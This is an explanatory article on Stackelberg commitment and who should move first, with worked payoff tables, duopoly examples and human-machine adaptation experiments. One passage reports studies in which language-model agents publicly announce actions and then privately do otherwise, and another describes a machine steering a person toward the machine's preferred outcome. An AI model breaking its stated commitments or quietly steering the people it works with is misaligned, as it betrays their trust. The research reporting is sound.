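# Who Should Commit First When AI Agents and Humans Make Interdependent Decisions

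## What it means to commit first

A car in the left lane of a highway is approaching a stopped fire truck, and a second car is beside it in the right lane. The first driver can change lanes ahead of the second car or drop back and merge behind it. The second driver can hold speed or slow down to open a gap. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, use this scene to show how much the outcome depends on the order of commitment. If the first driver starts across and clearly will not turn back, the second does best to brake, but if the second driver clearly will not brake, the first does best to drop back. The driver who commits first ends up in front, even though the road and both drivers' preferences are the same in each case.

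Game theorists study such situations with the Stackelberg model, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In 1934 he described a market in which one firm sets its output and a rival then chooses its own. Researchers have since applied the model to airport patrols, lane changes and trade between software agents. In many of these settings, at least one party is now an AI system, and someone has to decide whether that system should commit first and let others adjust, or wait and adjust to them.

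### Leaders, followers and equilibria

Committing to a strategy means fixing it so that the other party can rely on it not changing in response to what they do. The leader commits first, expecting the follower to respond. The follower learns the leader's strategy before choosing its response. A strategy can be a single action, such as changing lanes in front of another car, or a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities, called a mixed strategy.

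A best response is the choice that serves a party best, given what the other is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither party gains by changing alone, and it is the usual prediction when both choose at once. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader picks its best commitment and the follower best-responds to it. Write x for the leader's strategy, y for the follower's, u_L for the leader's payoff and BR(x) for the set of the follower's best responses to x. The leader then picks

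$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x, y).$$

In the formula, the leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible commitment, calculates its own resulting payoff, and chooses the commitment with the highest payoff.

The follower's payoffs enter only through BR(x), so the leader and follower need to know different things. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the leader has to know the follower's payoffs, while the follower only has to see the commitment. When both sides choose at once, each generally has to reason about the other's payoffs. This difference seems to matter for people who cannot read an AI system's goals, because if the system visibly commits first, they only need to know what it will do.

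### A game worked through

Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which the Nash and Stackelberg predictions differ. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column c | Column d |
|---|---|---|
| Row a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the row player does better with a than with b whatever the column player does, since 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2. The column player can work that out and will choose c, the better reply to a. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore a with c, where each player gets 1. The row player would do better with b and d, and the column player would do no worse, but they cannot reach that outcome because a row player who expected d would switch to a and get 3.

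Now suppose the row player commits to b. The column player then chooses between payoffs of 0 and 1, so it picks d, and the row player gets 2. The row player has doubled its payoff by giving up an option that was better in every case.

A mixed commitment does better still. Let p be the probability that the row player plays a. The column player then expects p from c and 1 − p from d, so d is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. If the column player chooses d, the row player expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The row player therefore does best by committing to p = 1/2, the highest value at which d is still a best response, for an expected payoff of 2.5. The row player plays b half the time only because playing it less often would lead the column player to choose c.

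The column player gets 1 at the Nash equilibrium, 1 when the row player commits to b, and only 0.5 when the row player commits to the even mix. Moving from the Nash equilibrium to the commitment to b raises the combined payoff from 2 to 3, and the row player gets the whole gain. Moving from b to the even mix leaves the total at 3 but shifts half a point from the column player to the row player. In this game, whether the leader gains at the follower's expense depends on which strategy the leader commits to.

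An even mix is worth 2.5 to the row player only if the column player knows the odds but doesn't see how the coin falls before replying. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) works through the same game and stresses that committing to a mix is not the same as randomising over which action to commit to. If the column player sees the result first, they reply to a with c and to b with d, and the row player averages 1.5.

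### When the follower is indifferent

At exactly one half, the column player earns 0.5 from either column, so c and d are both best responses. The row player gets 2.5 if the column player picks d, but only 0.5 if the column player picks c. The 2.5 figure therefore assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which is what the inner "max" in the formula means. Game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The weak version assumes that ties go against the leader.

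In this game, the leader barely needs the convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the row player plays a with probability 0.49 and b with probability 0.51, the column player strictly prefers d and the row player expects 2.49. Playing a with probability 0.499 raises this to 2.499, and the payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability approaches 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) restates the general theorem from *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) that, for almost all payoff tables, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value however the follower breaks ties. The exceptions include some security games, where scheduling limits can rule out the small change in probabilities that the leader needs.

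A small change in the mix protects the leader against an indifferent follower, but does much less against one who makes mistakes. At 0.49, a column player who wrongly picks c loses only 0.02, but the row player's expected payoff drops from 2.49 to 0.49. Bulinski and colleagues prove that this fragility is the normal case. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single action to which the follower has only one best response, or a mix at which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The leader can reduce the risk by choosing a mix further from the point where the follower is indifferent. At 0.4, the row player expects 2.4, and the same mistake loses the column player 0.2, which even a careless person is more likely to notice. How far to move depends on how reliably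 the follower best-responds, which is an empirical question, especially when the follower is human.

### Early, binding, or in charge

Commitment means being unable to revise a decision. In ordinary speech, "going first" can mean this, but it can also mean acting earlier in time or having authority over the other party, neither of which is commitment.

Conitzer names two requirements for committing first: the leader cannot backtrack, and the follower sees the commitment before choosing. A driver who drifts toward the lane line has acted early but has not committed if they can still drift back. Commitment can also precede action, as when a police force fixes the odds of a patrol before it sets out. Stating "I will play b" fails the first requirement because the row player would always gain a point by switching to a. The column player foresees the switch, and both end up back at a payoff of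 1. On the second requirement, Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a player is not a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy.

Experiments with language models show that announcing an action does little to commit a player to it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a set of one-shot games in which each player had publicly announced an action, then let the model choose its real action in private. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers wrote the announcements, so one could object that the models had not made the promises they were counted as breaking.

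In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided that objection by having groups of five agents plan privately, announce in turn and then act, for ten rounds. They used GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, all since superseded. Groups of Llama agents broke their announcements 10.2% of the time in one game and 98.6% in another. In a game where diners split a bill equally, a lone Llama agent among four Claude agents had an average payoff of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. It did slightly worse, averaging −0.10, when it announced last and could see every other announcement.

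This is good evidence that speaking order and commitment differ, but weaker evidence about the risks of following. The Llama agent lost because it treated the announcements as an agreement. A strict Stackelberg follower would have ordered the expensive dish even if it believed every announcement, because that dish is the best response in that game to anything the others do.

Authority also differs from commitment. A row player who could dictate the other's move would play a, order d and get 3, leaving the column player with nothing. No commitment in this game gives the row player that much, because a Stackelberg follower is still free to choose and the leader has to make the desired reply worth choosing. Authority can also interfere with commitment. If a supervisor can stop or redirect an AI system at any moment, neither of them has fixed a course that outsiders can rely on. Garrido-Merchán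 similarly argues that a leader whose owners can retrain it has not committed, so its credibility depends on the training pipeline and not on the game. In that account, the closest machine counterpart to a credible promise is a model with frozen weights.

Having authority and being a Stackelberg leader sometimes coincide. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace that sets its sellers' fees. The marketplace has the authority to write the rules, but it becomes a Stackelberg leader only to the extent that it sticks to them.

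### Four ways the roles can fall

The model assumes that both parties know who leads. Two cars that cannot communicate have no agreement about this, so Geary and colleagues consider what happens under each combination of assumptions the cars could make about who leads. The same analysis works for the game above if both players stick to single actions and each plays its part in the equilibrium it expects.

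| Who acts as leader | Merging cars | Row and column players |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, or the row player | Car 1 merges ahead, car 2 yields | b and d: 2, 1 |
| Car 2, or the column player | Car 2 continues, car 1 merges behind | a and c: 1, 1 |
| Both | Both go for the same space | b and c: 0, 0 |
| Neither | Each makes way for the other | a and d: 3, 0 |

The last two rows show role conflict, in which both parties act as leader or both act as follower. On the road, both kinds are bad because two leaders may crash and two followers may stop to let each other through. In the payoff table, two leaders get nothing, but when both players follow, the row player gets 3 at the column player's expense. Because role conflict does not always hurt both sides, one of them may have no reason to resolve it.

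Whether the parties would agree on who should lead depends on the game. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) calls a solution concurrent when both players prefer the same leader, nonconcurrent when each does better by leading, and a stalemate when each would rather follow. The merging-cars game is nonconcurrent. The row and column players don't disagree about who leads as long as the leader must commit to a single action, because the column player gets 1 whoever leads. If the row player can commit to a mix of actions, the column player gets 0.5 as follower and 1 as leader, so both players want to lead.

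Designers of AI systems often assume who commits first. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), a single binary input sets whether the driving controller acts as leader or follower. As leader, the controller computes the best commitment for its own car; as follower, it computes what the other car would do as leader and returns the best reply to that. Both calculations depend on the input being correct, but a human driver in the next lane doesn't know how it is set.

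An AI system that leads has to make its commitment visible and hard to undo, and its lead may or may not leave the follower worse off. If an AI system follows, a leader who knows its payoffs can steer it more easily the more reliably it best-responds. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues had two AI agents trade ammunition in a video game, prices and payoffs shifted in favour of whichever agent led, buyer or seller. If both sides try to lead, one has to abandon a commitment that was valuable because it was supposed to be irreversible. If both wait, one has to move without knowing how the other will respond, and a system built only to respond has no rule for doing that.

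## What each role is worth in different games

In the game above, the power to commit raised the row player's payoff from 1 to 2.5. Von Stengel and Zamir prove that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Their theorem only compares leading with moving at the same time, though. A party choosing a role also needs to compare leading with following, because following gives a higher payoff in some markets.

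### Why the leader can match any Nash payoff

Take any Nash equilibrium and write x^N for the leader's strategy in it and y^N for the follower's. The leader can simply commit to x^N. By definition y^N is a best response to x^N, so the follower can do no better than play it, and the leader gets its Nash payoff. The leader will choose a different commitment only if that pays more, so

$$\max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x, y)\ \geq\ u_L(x^N, y^N).$$

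The inequality assumes that a follower who is indifferent between actions chooses the one that is best for the leader. This assumption matters only in exceptional games, where the leader may have a range of possible payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir compare that whole range with the range of Nash payoffs.

Their result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player its own part, and neither gains by disobeying. Each action recommended to the follower is a best response to the mix of leader actions that are likely given that recommendation. The leader can commit to one of these mixes without the mediator. If it chooses the one that gives it the highest payoff, it gets at least the average over all of them, which is what it would get with the mediator.

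Matching pennies shows why the leader has to be able to commit to a mixed strategy. Each player picks heads or tails, and the leader wins 1 from the follower if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both toss fair coins and expect 0. A leader who commits to heads loses 1 for certain, because the follower will play tails. The proof fails here because the leader's Nash strategy is the coin toss, which a leader restricted to single actions cannot commit to. A leader who can commit to the coin toss expects 0, the same as in simultaneous play. In every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the leader's best mixed commitment is worth exactly the Nash payoff.

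Partial commitment can leave a leader worse off than no commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study leaders who can only commit to staying within one of several sets of actions, such as a range of outputs. If the sets are ranges that don't overlap, the leader's payoff lies between its simultaneous and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections of sets, the leader can get less than its lowest payoff from simultaneous play.

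### Competing on quantity and competing on price

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 30 per unit, and the market price is 150 minus their combined output. If its rival produces q units, a firm earns the most by producing (120 − q)/2. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 40, the price is 70, and each earns 1600. If one firm leads by committing to q units, it can expect the follower to produce (120 − q)/2. The leader's profit is then q(120 − q)/2, which is largest when q is 60. The follower produces 30, the price falls to 60, and the leader earns 1800 while the follower earns 900.

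Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. Each sells 24 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q its rival's, and production costs nothing. A firm's best response to q is to charge (24 + q)/4. If the firms set prices simultaneously, each charges 8 and earns 128. A leader charging p expects the follower to charge (24 + p)/4, so the leader's profit is p(30 − 1.75p), which is largest when p is about 8.57. The follower then charges about 8.14.

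| | Simultaneous | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity chosen | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Profit | 1600 | 1800 | 900 |
| Price chosen | 8 | 8.57 | 8.14 |
| Profit | 128 | 128.6 | 132.6 |

Both firms gain from having a price leader, but the follower gains about eight times as much. Van Damme and Hurkens (2001) explain why in *Endogenous Price Leadership*. If the follower matched the leader's price of 8.57, both would earn about 132.2. The follower earns slightly more by undercutting, which costs the leader almost all of what it would have gained.

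The two markets differ in the slope of the best response. When a firm raises its output, its rival's best response is to produce less, so a quantity leader expands and the follower cuts back. When a firm raises its price, its rival's best response is to charge more too. A price leader therefore starts high to get the follower to raise its price, and the follower benefits from facing an expensive competitor. Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that identical players do better moving first when best responses slope downward and second when they slope upward. Sellers whose pricing algorithms update at different speeds can fall into these roles without anyone choosing them.

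Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, shows that in a broad class of symmetric games the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. The follower loses if the leader's choice is worse for it than the Nash choice, as 60 units is, and gains if the leader's choice is better for it. When the follower gains, the leader gains less, because the follower raises its price by less than the leader does and because the leader has given up the chance to best-respond. Identical players therefore tend to want the same role, which makes it difficult for them to agree on who moves first, as von Stengel (2003) noted in an earlier version of the paper.

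### When both parties can choose their moment

The economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed two models of that choice in 1990. In the first, called observable delay, each firm makes a binding announcement to move early or late, and both then act in the announced order. With the quantity figures above, a firm gets more by announcing "early" whatever its rival announces: 1600 instead of 900 if the rival is early, and 1800 instead of 1600 if the rival is late. Both therefore announce "early", and neither leads. With the price figures, each firm does better to choose the opposite of its rival's timing, so one of them leads, but the model doesn't determine which.

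Hamilton and Slutsky's second model, called action commitment, is closer to the situation of two drivers or two software agents who cannot talk beforehand. A firm that moves early must set its quantity or price without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits sees any early choice before making its own. If each firm either commits to its leader quantity of 60 or waits, the profits are as follows, with firm 1's listed first.

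| | Firm 2 commits to 60 | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 commits to 60 | 0, 0 | 1800, 900 |
| Firm 1 waits | 900, 1800 | 1600, 1600 |

The full game has three equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In two of them one firm leads and the other waits, with a different firm leading in each. In the third, both commit early to 40 units. Hamilton and Slutsky set the third aside because waiting is at least as profitable as committing to 40, whatever the rival does. If the firms are identical, there is no basis for choosing between the other two. If both firms commit to the leader's quantity, the price falls to 30 and neither makes a profit.

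In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) predict which firm will lead when one has lower costs. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 42 while firm 2's stays at 30. By their formulas, leading instead of moving simultaneously adds 242 to firm 2's profit but only 128 to firm 1's. If both commit to their leader quantities, firm 2 still makes 396, while firm 1 loses 288. The high-cost firm therefore gains less from leading and earns less if both firms try to lead.

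Van Damme and Hurkens predict which firm will lead using risk dominance, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion for choosing between two equilibria when the players don't know which one to expect. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone. When firm 2 leads, it would lose 242 by waiting and firm 1 would lose 729 by also committing, so the product is 176,418. When firm 1 leads, the losses are 128 and 900, and the product is 115,200. Risk dominance therefore predicts that firm 2, the low-cost firm, will lead. Van Damme and Hurkens get the same answer for the full game, where firms can commit to any quantity, by modelling how two uncertain players would gradually bring their expectations into line.

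The low-cost firm also leads in their model of price competition, where leading is the worse role. Both firms would like to wait, but the high-cost firm gains more from waiting, so the low-cost firm commits first. Of these two models, the low-cost firm gets its preferred role only in quantity competition. The two-by-two shortcut gives the wrong answer for prices, so there is reason to be cautious about using a small table to identify the leader. Risk dominance is also a theory of how careful reasoners would coordinate, and real firms or AI agents may reason differently.

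Uncertainty about the other side's plan favours waiting. Suppose a firm with a unit cost of 30 expects its rival to commit to 60 units on average. If the rival is certain to choose 60, the firm earns 900 by waiting and responding. If the rival is equally likely to choose 40 or 80, the firm earns 1600 or 400, an average of 1000, because it can adjust to whichever happens. A firm that has already fixed its output does not get this benefit. Van Damme and Hurkens also describe earlier models with uncertain demand, in which two similar firms both tend to wait if the uncertainty is large, and a firm that knows much more about demand than its rival may become the leader.

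Would-be leaders could also agree on a joint commitment. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) studies games with several leaders, in which a device privately recommends an action to each player according to an agreed plan. Any leader can opt out and become a follower, and the others see it do so. The paper proves that every finite game has a plan from which no leader gains by opting out. A correlated equilibrium always provides one, since the device can keep using it whoever leaves. But the leaders who stay in have to be bound to follow their recommendations, so the agreement still depends on some outside means of enforcing commitments.

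### When the follower cannot see clearly

In all of these models, the follower sees an early move perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the first-mover advantage. In the row and column game, suppose the row player commits to an action and the column player gets a report of it that is right 99% of the time. If the column player is certain that the row player chooses b, it will treat any report of "a" as an error and still play d. The row player can then switch to a and get 3, so committing to b for certain cannot be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in single actions is a with c, where the row player gets 1, the same as if it had not led.

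Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) point out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They show that the game he analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the row and column game, the row player plays b 99% of the time and a the other 1%. A report of "a" is then equally likely to be a real a or a misreported b, so the column player is indifferent and can respond to it with c about 51% of the time. That is just enough to remove the row player's incentive to choose a more often. The row player's expected payoff is about 1.99, compared with 2 under perfect observation. The leader keeps its advantage because it occasionally deviates, which gives the follower a reason to act on the reports.

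In Huck and Müller's (1998) *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, people played three versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, with reports of differing quality. Experienced players' behaviour did not fit Bagwell's prediction and gave some support to the near-Stackelberg equilibrium, even though one might doubt that people would hit on such finely balanced probabilities. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the theoretical defence to more players by showing that, for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives small noise.

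The effort of observing a commitment, even if small, may be a more serious problem than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that in many standard games, including quantity competition, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe it at all. A follower that already expects a particular commitment has no reason to check it, so the leader has no reason to keep to it. An AI developer that publishes a system's policy could have this problem if users find the document too long to read, and a police force has a similar problem if attackers don't study its patrols.

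### What people do when they can take the lead

Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, tested the action-commitment model on 70 students, who were paired at random in every round. Each student played a firm in a two-firm market where the price was 30 minus total output and each unit cost 6. They could set their output in the first period or wait until the second, after seeing what the other had done. If both firms choose at the same time, the Nash prediction is that each produces 8 units and earns 64. A Stackelberg leader should produce 12 and earn 72, and its follower should produce 6 and earn 36. If both produced 6, each would earn 72.

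Thirty students played 30 rounds with a large payoff table that let them choose any output from 3 to 15. They committed early 61% of the time, but only about 10% of those commitments were to the leader's 12 units, and outputs of 8 and 10 were much more common. The other 40 students played 10 rounds with a small table that allowed only 6, 8 or 12, and they committed early 34% of the time. Stackelberg outcomes made up about 5% of markets with either table. Simultaneous-play outcomes were the most common with both tables, at 14% with the large one and 45% with the small one.

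Leaders who asked for a lot did badly. These are the average profits by first-period choice.

| First-period choice | Large table | Small table |
|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| 8 units | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| 10 units | 52.2 | not available |
| 12 units | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Wait | 53.5 | 62.6 |

Some of the losses came from two players committing at once, but followers also retaliated. A profit-maximising follower cuts its output by half a unit for each unit the leader adds. In the last 15 rounds with the large table, followers instead raised theirs by 0.44 units on average. On Huck and colleagues' fitted line, a follower would produce almost 10 units if the leader produced 12. That would cut the leader's profit from 72 to about 25 and the follower's from 36 to about 21. Followers moved further from the best response as they gained experience, and leaders increasingly chose 6 or 7 units.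 One student who began by producing 12 units in most rounds produced only 8 in the last ten rounds.

When a leader produced 12, followers with the small table overproduced in 17 of 27 cases. Confusion about the payoffs is an unlikely explanation, because these followers nearly always best-responded to leaders who produced 6 or 8. Students couldn't count on meeting the same leader again, although with only ten people in a session, punishing one leader might still have taught the group something. How the leader got the role seems to have mattered too. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with the same payoffs but assigned roles, followers punished high outputs less severely and leaders produced more, averaging 10.2 units instead of 9.2.

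A dislike of unequal payoffs would explain the punishment, but *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (2006) points out that it cannot explain why so many people waited. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) propose limited reasoning as an alternative in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*. They assume that players differ in how many steps ahead they think, and that each believes the others think fewer steps ahead. With a realistic average number of steps, their model produces no Stackelberg equilibria. It predicts delay, and first movers who commit to a quantity between the simultaneous and full leader quantities, much as the students did.

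People also wait when, in theory, they have a clear reason not to. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested the observable-delay model with quantity competition, where both players should announce "early", but a substantial proportion chose the later period. Fonseca and colleagues found that, given how people behaved once the order was set, the choice of timing had become closer to a coordination game, in which each player does best to pick the same period as the other. The advantage of leading in the payoff table depended on the follower producing less in response, which many people in these experiments would not do.

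## How speed of adaptation decides which side leads

Spammers and the operator of a spam filter never agree on who moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* to argue that who leads depends on how often each side updates. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers can learn what gets through and write their emails to suit, so the operator leads. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has adjusted to them.

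In repeated play like this, the faster side has time to reach a best response before the slower side moves again. A slower side that anticipates this faces the leader's problem of choosing an action in light of how the other will respond, even if neither has announced a role. The slower side can still change course, but its choice lasts long enough for the faster side to treat it as fixed.

### A person and a machine adjusting to each other

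Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this in three online experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar showed the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor position h and on a number m that the machine chose and the participant never saw. The machine could see h and had a cost function of its own:

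$$c_H(h,m)=\tfrac{1}{2}h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac{1}{3}hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

$$c_M(h,m)=\tfrac{1}{2}m^2+h^2-hm$$

Each side wants to minimize its own cost. The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is zero at h = m = 0, so their goals differ but aren't opposed. The person's best response to a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's best response to h is m = h. Both hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the person leads, they can count on the machine to match h, so their cost is lowest at h = 0.2.

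These are the costs at the four outcomes that matter in the experiments.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent-conjectures equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly moving m a little in the direction that lowered its own cost. With this cost function, each step closes a fraction α of the gap between m and h, and α is the machine's adaptation rate. Participants played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven rates from 0 to 1. At rate 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and at rate 1 it copied the cursor immediately. The software flipped left and right at random between trials so that participants could not memorise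 a good position.

As the adaptation rate rose, play moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. At rate 0, participants' actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction, and at rate 1 the reverse was true. This shift benefits the person and, in theory, leaves the machine's cost unchanged at 0.020.

Participants could lead without realising it. When the machine is fast, the bar already reflects its response by the time the person sees it. Someone who tries different positions and keeps the best one will therefore find the leader's choice without knowing what the machine is doing.

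Being slower is not enough to lead, though. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if the person had also used gradient descent on their own action, changing the machine's rate would not have changed where play could settle. Gradient descent follows the effect of h on the person's cost while treating m as fixed. That effect is h − m/3 + 2/15, and when m equals h, it is zero only at h = −0.2. The person would therefore end up at the Nash equilibrium however fast the machine adapted.

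The result at rate 0 is also less informative than it looks, because it shows only that people best-respond to a constant. A machine that never moves has committed to an action, so it is not a slow follower. It produced the Nash outcome because the researchers had fixed it at its Nash action. If they had fixed it at −0.08 instead, the person's best response would have been −0.16, the machine's cost would have been 0.016, and the machine would have been an ordinary Stackelberg leader.

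### What the person can see

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the first experiment with cursors that moved in two dimensions and an AI that chose two numbers. They used five adaptation rates and 30 participants for each version of the game. When participants saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle, the pattern was the same. They ended near the Nash equilibrium at a rate of 0.001, about halfway to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.01, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1. But the AI started these trials at 0.1 on each of its dimensions, close to its Nash action of 0.13, so a slow AI would have stayed near there for a while whatever the person did.

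The AI did best on its own objective at the middle rate, because the game was designed with the AI's optimum halfway between the two equilibria. An AI free to set its own speed would have had a reason to avoid both extremes.

A second group saw a grid of dots around the cursor, shaded to show what their cost would be at nearby positions if the AI's current action stayed the same. This gave them the information that gradient descent uses, and their choices shifted towards the Nash equilibrium. At the middle rate, their costs were higher than at a rate ten times slower. The extra information about their own costs may have made participants worse leaders because it left out the AI's response.

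A difference in sampling rate may also explain part of the shift. The software recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the grid. If the AI updated once per sample, then at the same nominal rate it adapted two and a half times more slowly in real time for people using the grid, and a slower AI also moves play towards the Nash equilibrium.

Roles can also emerge when both sides update equally often. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had people repeatedly play a two-action game in which both players would earn the same if they mixed their actions in the Nash proportions. The first player's biggest prize came from the action those proportions favoured, while the second player's came from the other action. The second player tended to choose the action with the biggest prize too often, and only 15% of people in that role beat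 their opponent. People in the first role also scored more against learning algorithms. Griessinger and colleagues call the first player the leader because that player had more influence over the other's behaviour. This is a looser meaning of leading than Stackelberg's, since neither player had committed to anything. In the second role, the people who lost least were those whose play fitted a model of someone who considers how their own moves affect the opponent's next one.

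### When the machine models the person

In their second experiment, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine a rule, m = Lh, and let it change the slope L between trials. The machine started at L = 1, which meant copying the cursor. Trials came in pairs, and in the second trial of each pair the machine added a small constant to its rule. By comparing how far h and m moved, it estimated how much the person changed h when m rose by one unit. It then calculated the best rule against someone who responded that way.

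In theory, when L is 1, the person lowers h by 0.2 for each unit that the machine adds to m. The machine's best rule against that response has a slope of about 1.17. But the person responds differently to the steeper rule, so the machine has to estimate the response again and recalculate its rule. The process settles when L is about 1.35 and the person lowers h by 0.54 per unit. Each side is then correct about how the other responds and has the best policy given that belief. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, or a consistent-conjectures equilibrium for short.

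Over ten rounds, the machine's rule moved significantly towards this prediction. The actions moved in the same direction, but that change was not statistically significant. The machine's estimates of how people responded were close to the theoretical values throughout.

The change helped the person and hurt the machine, whose predicted cost roughly doubled, from 0.020 to 0.043. Although the machine predicted the person accurately, it behaved like a follower because at each update it treated the person's way of responding as fixed, when that response depended on the machine's own rule.

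Other systems estimate a person's goals directly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot assisted 20 people with wrist movements while estimating the cost function each seemed to be minimising. For a representative participant, the estimate stabilised in about 20 seconds, at what the paper calls an apparent Nash equilibrium. If a machine can settle on a model of its partner that quickly, the person may spend little time adjusting to an unresponsive machine.

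### Committing to a rule for responding

The machine in the third experiment also started from m = h. In each pair of trials, it tried two slightly different values of the slope L, compared its own costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them, without estimating how the person responded. Over ten pairs, play moved from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium to the machine's optimum.

To see why this works, suppose that the person is at h = 0, where the machine wants them, and m is therefore also 0. Raising h slightly has two effects on the person's cost:

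- The direct effect of a higher h is to raise the cost at a rate of 2/15.
- The machine's rule also raises m by L times as much, and a higher m lowers the person's cost at a rate of 22/75.

The net effect is 2/15 − (22/75)L. The person does better by moving below 0 if L is small and above 0 if L is large, as it is when the machine copies the cursor. When L = 5/11, the two effects cancel and the person has no reason to move in either direction. So h stays at 0, the rule sets m to 0, and the machine's cost is zero.

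The same result comes from minimising the person's cost for any given L, which gives

$$h=\frac{22L-10}{35L^2-50L+75}.$$

With L = 1 this is 0.2, the human-led Stackelberg choice, and with L = 5/11 it is 0.

Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg strategy. An ordinary Stackelberg leader commits to an action, while a reverse Stackelberg leader commits to a rule for responding to each action the follower might take. The machine is the leader here, even though it reacts to the person's actions throughout the experiment, because the person is choosing a best response to a rule that was already in place. A rule can also achieve more than a fixed action. The best fixed action would have lowered the machine's cost only to 0.016, because it gives the person no reason to choose 0.

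The rule works only if the machine follows it even when another action would have a lower cost. If the person moved to 0.2, the machine's best response would also be 0.2, with a cost of 0.020, but the rule sets m at about 0.09, with a cost of 0.026. If the machine switched to its best response, it would be back to copying the cursor and the person would lead again.

Theory on repeated games also suggests that acting first in a round can matter less than the rules the players follow. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* studies strategies that depend only on the previous round. In games with two actions, equilibria between these strategies still hold when one player must move first in every round.

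The machine's final costs in the third experiment were not significantly above the minimum, although its final slopes still differed from 5/11. With 20 people in the main experiment, failing to find a difference from the prediction is weak evidence of an exact match. The repetitions are better evidence that the method works, because Chasnov and colleagues got the same movement towards the machine's optimum when they started from L = 0, placed the optimum at nine different points, and used cost functions of another shape.

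Losing the lead raises the person's predicted cost from 0.080 to 0.096, compared with 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. They lose a quarter of the advantage they had gained from the machine's fast responses, but are still better off than if the machine had kept its action fixed at the Nash value.

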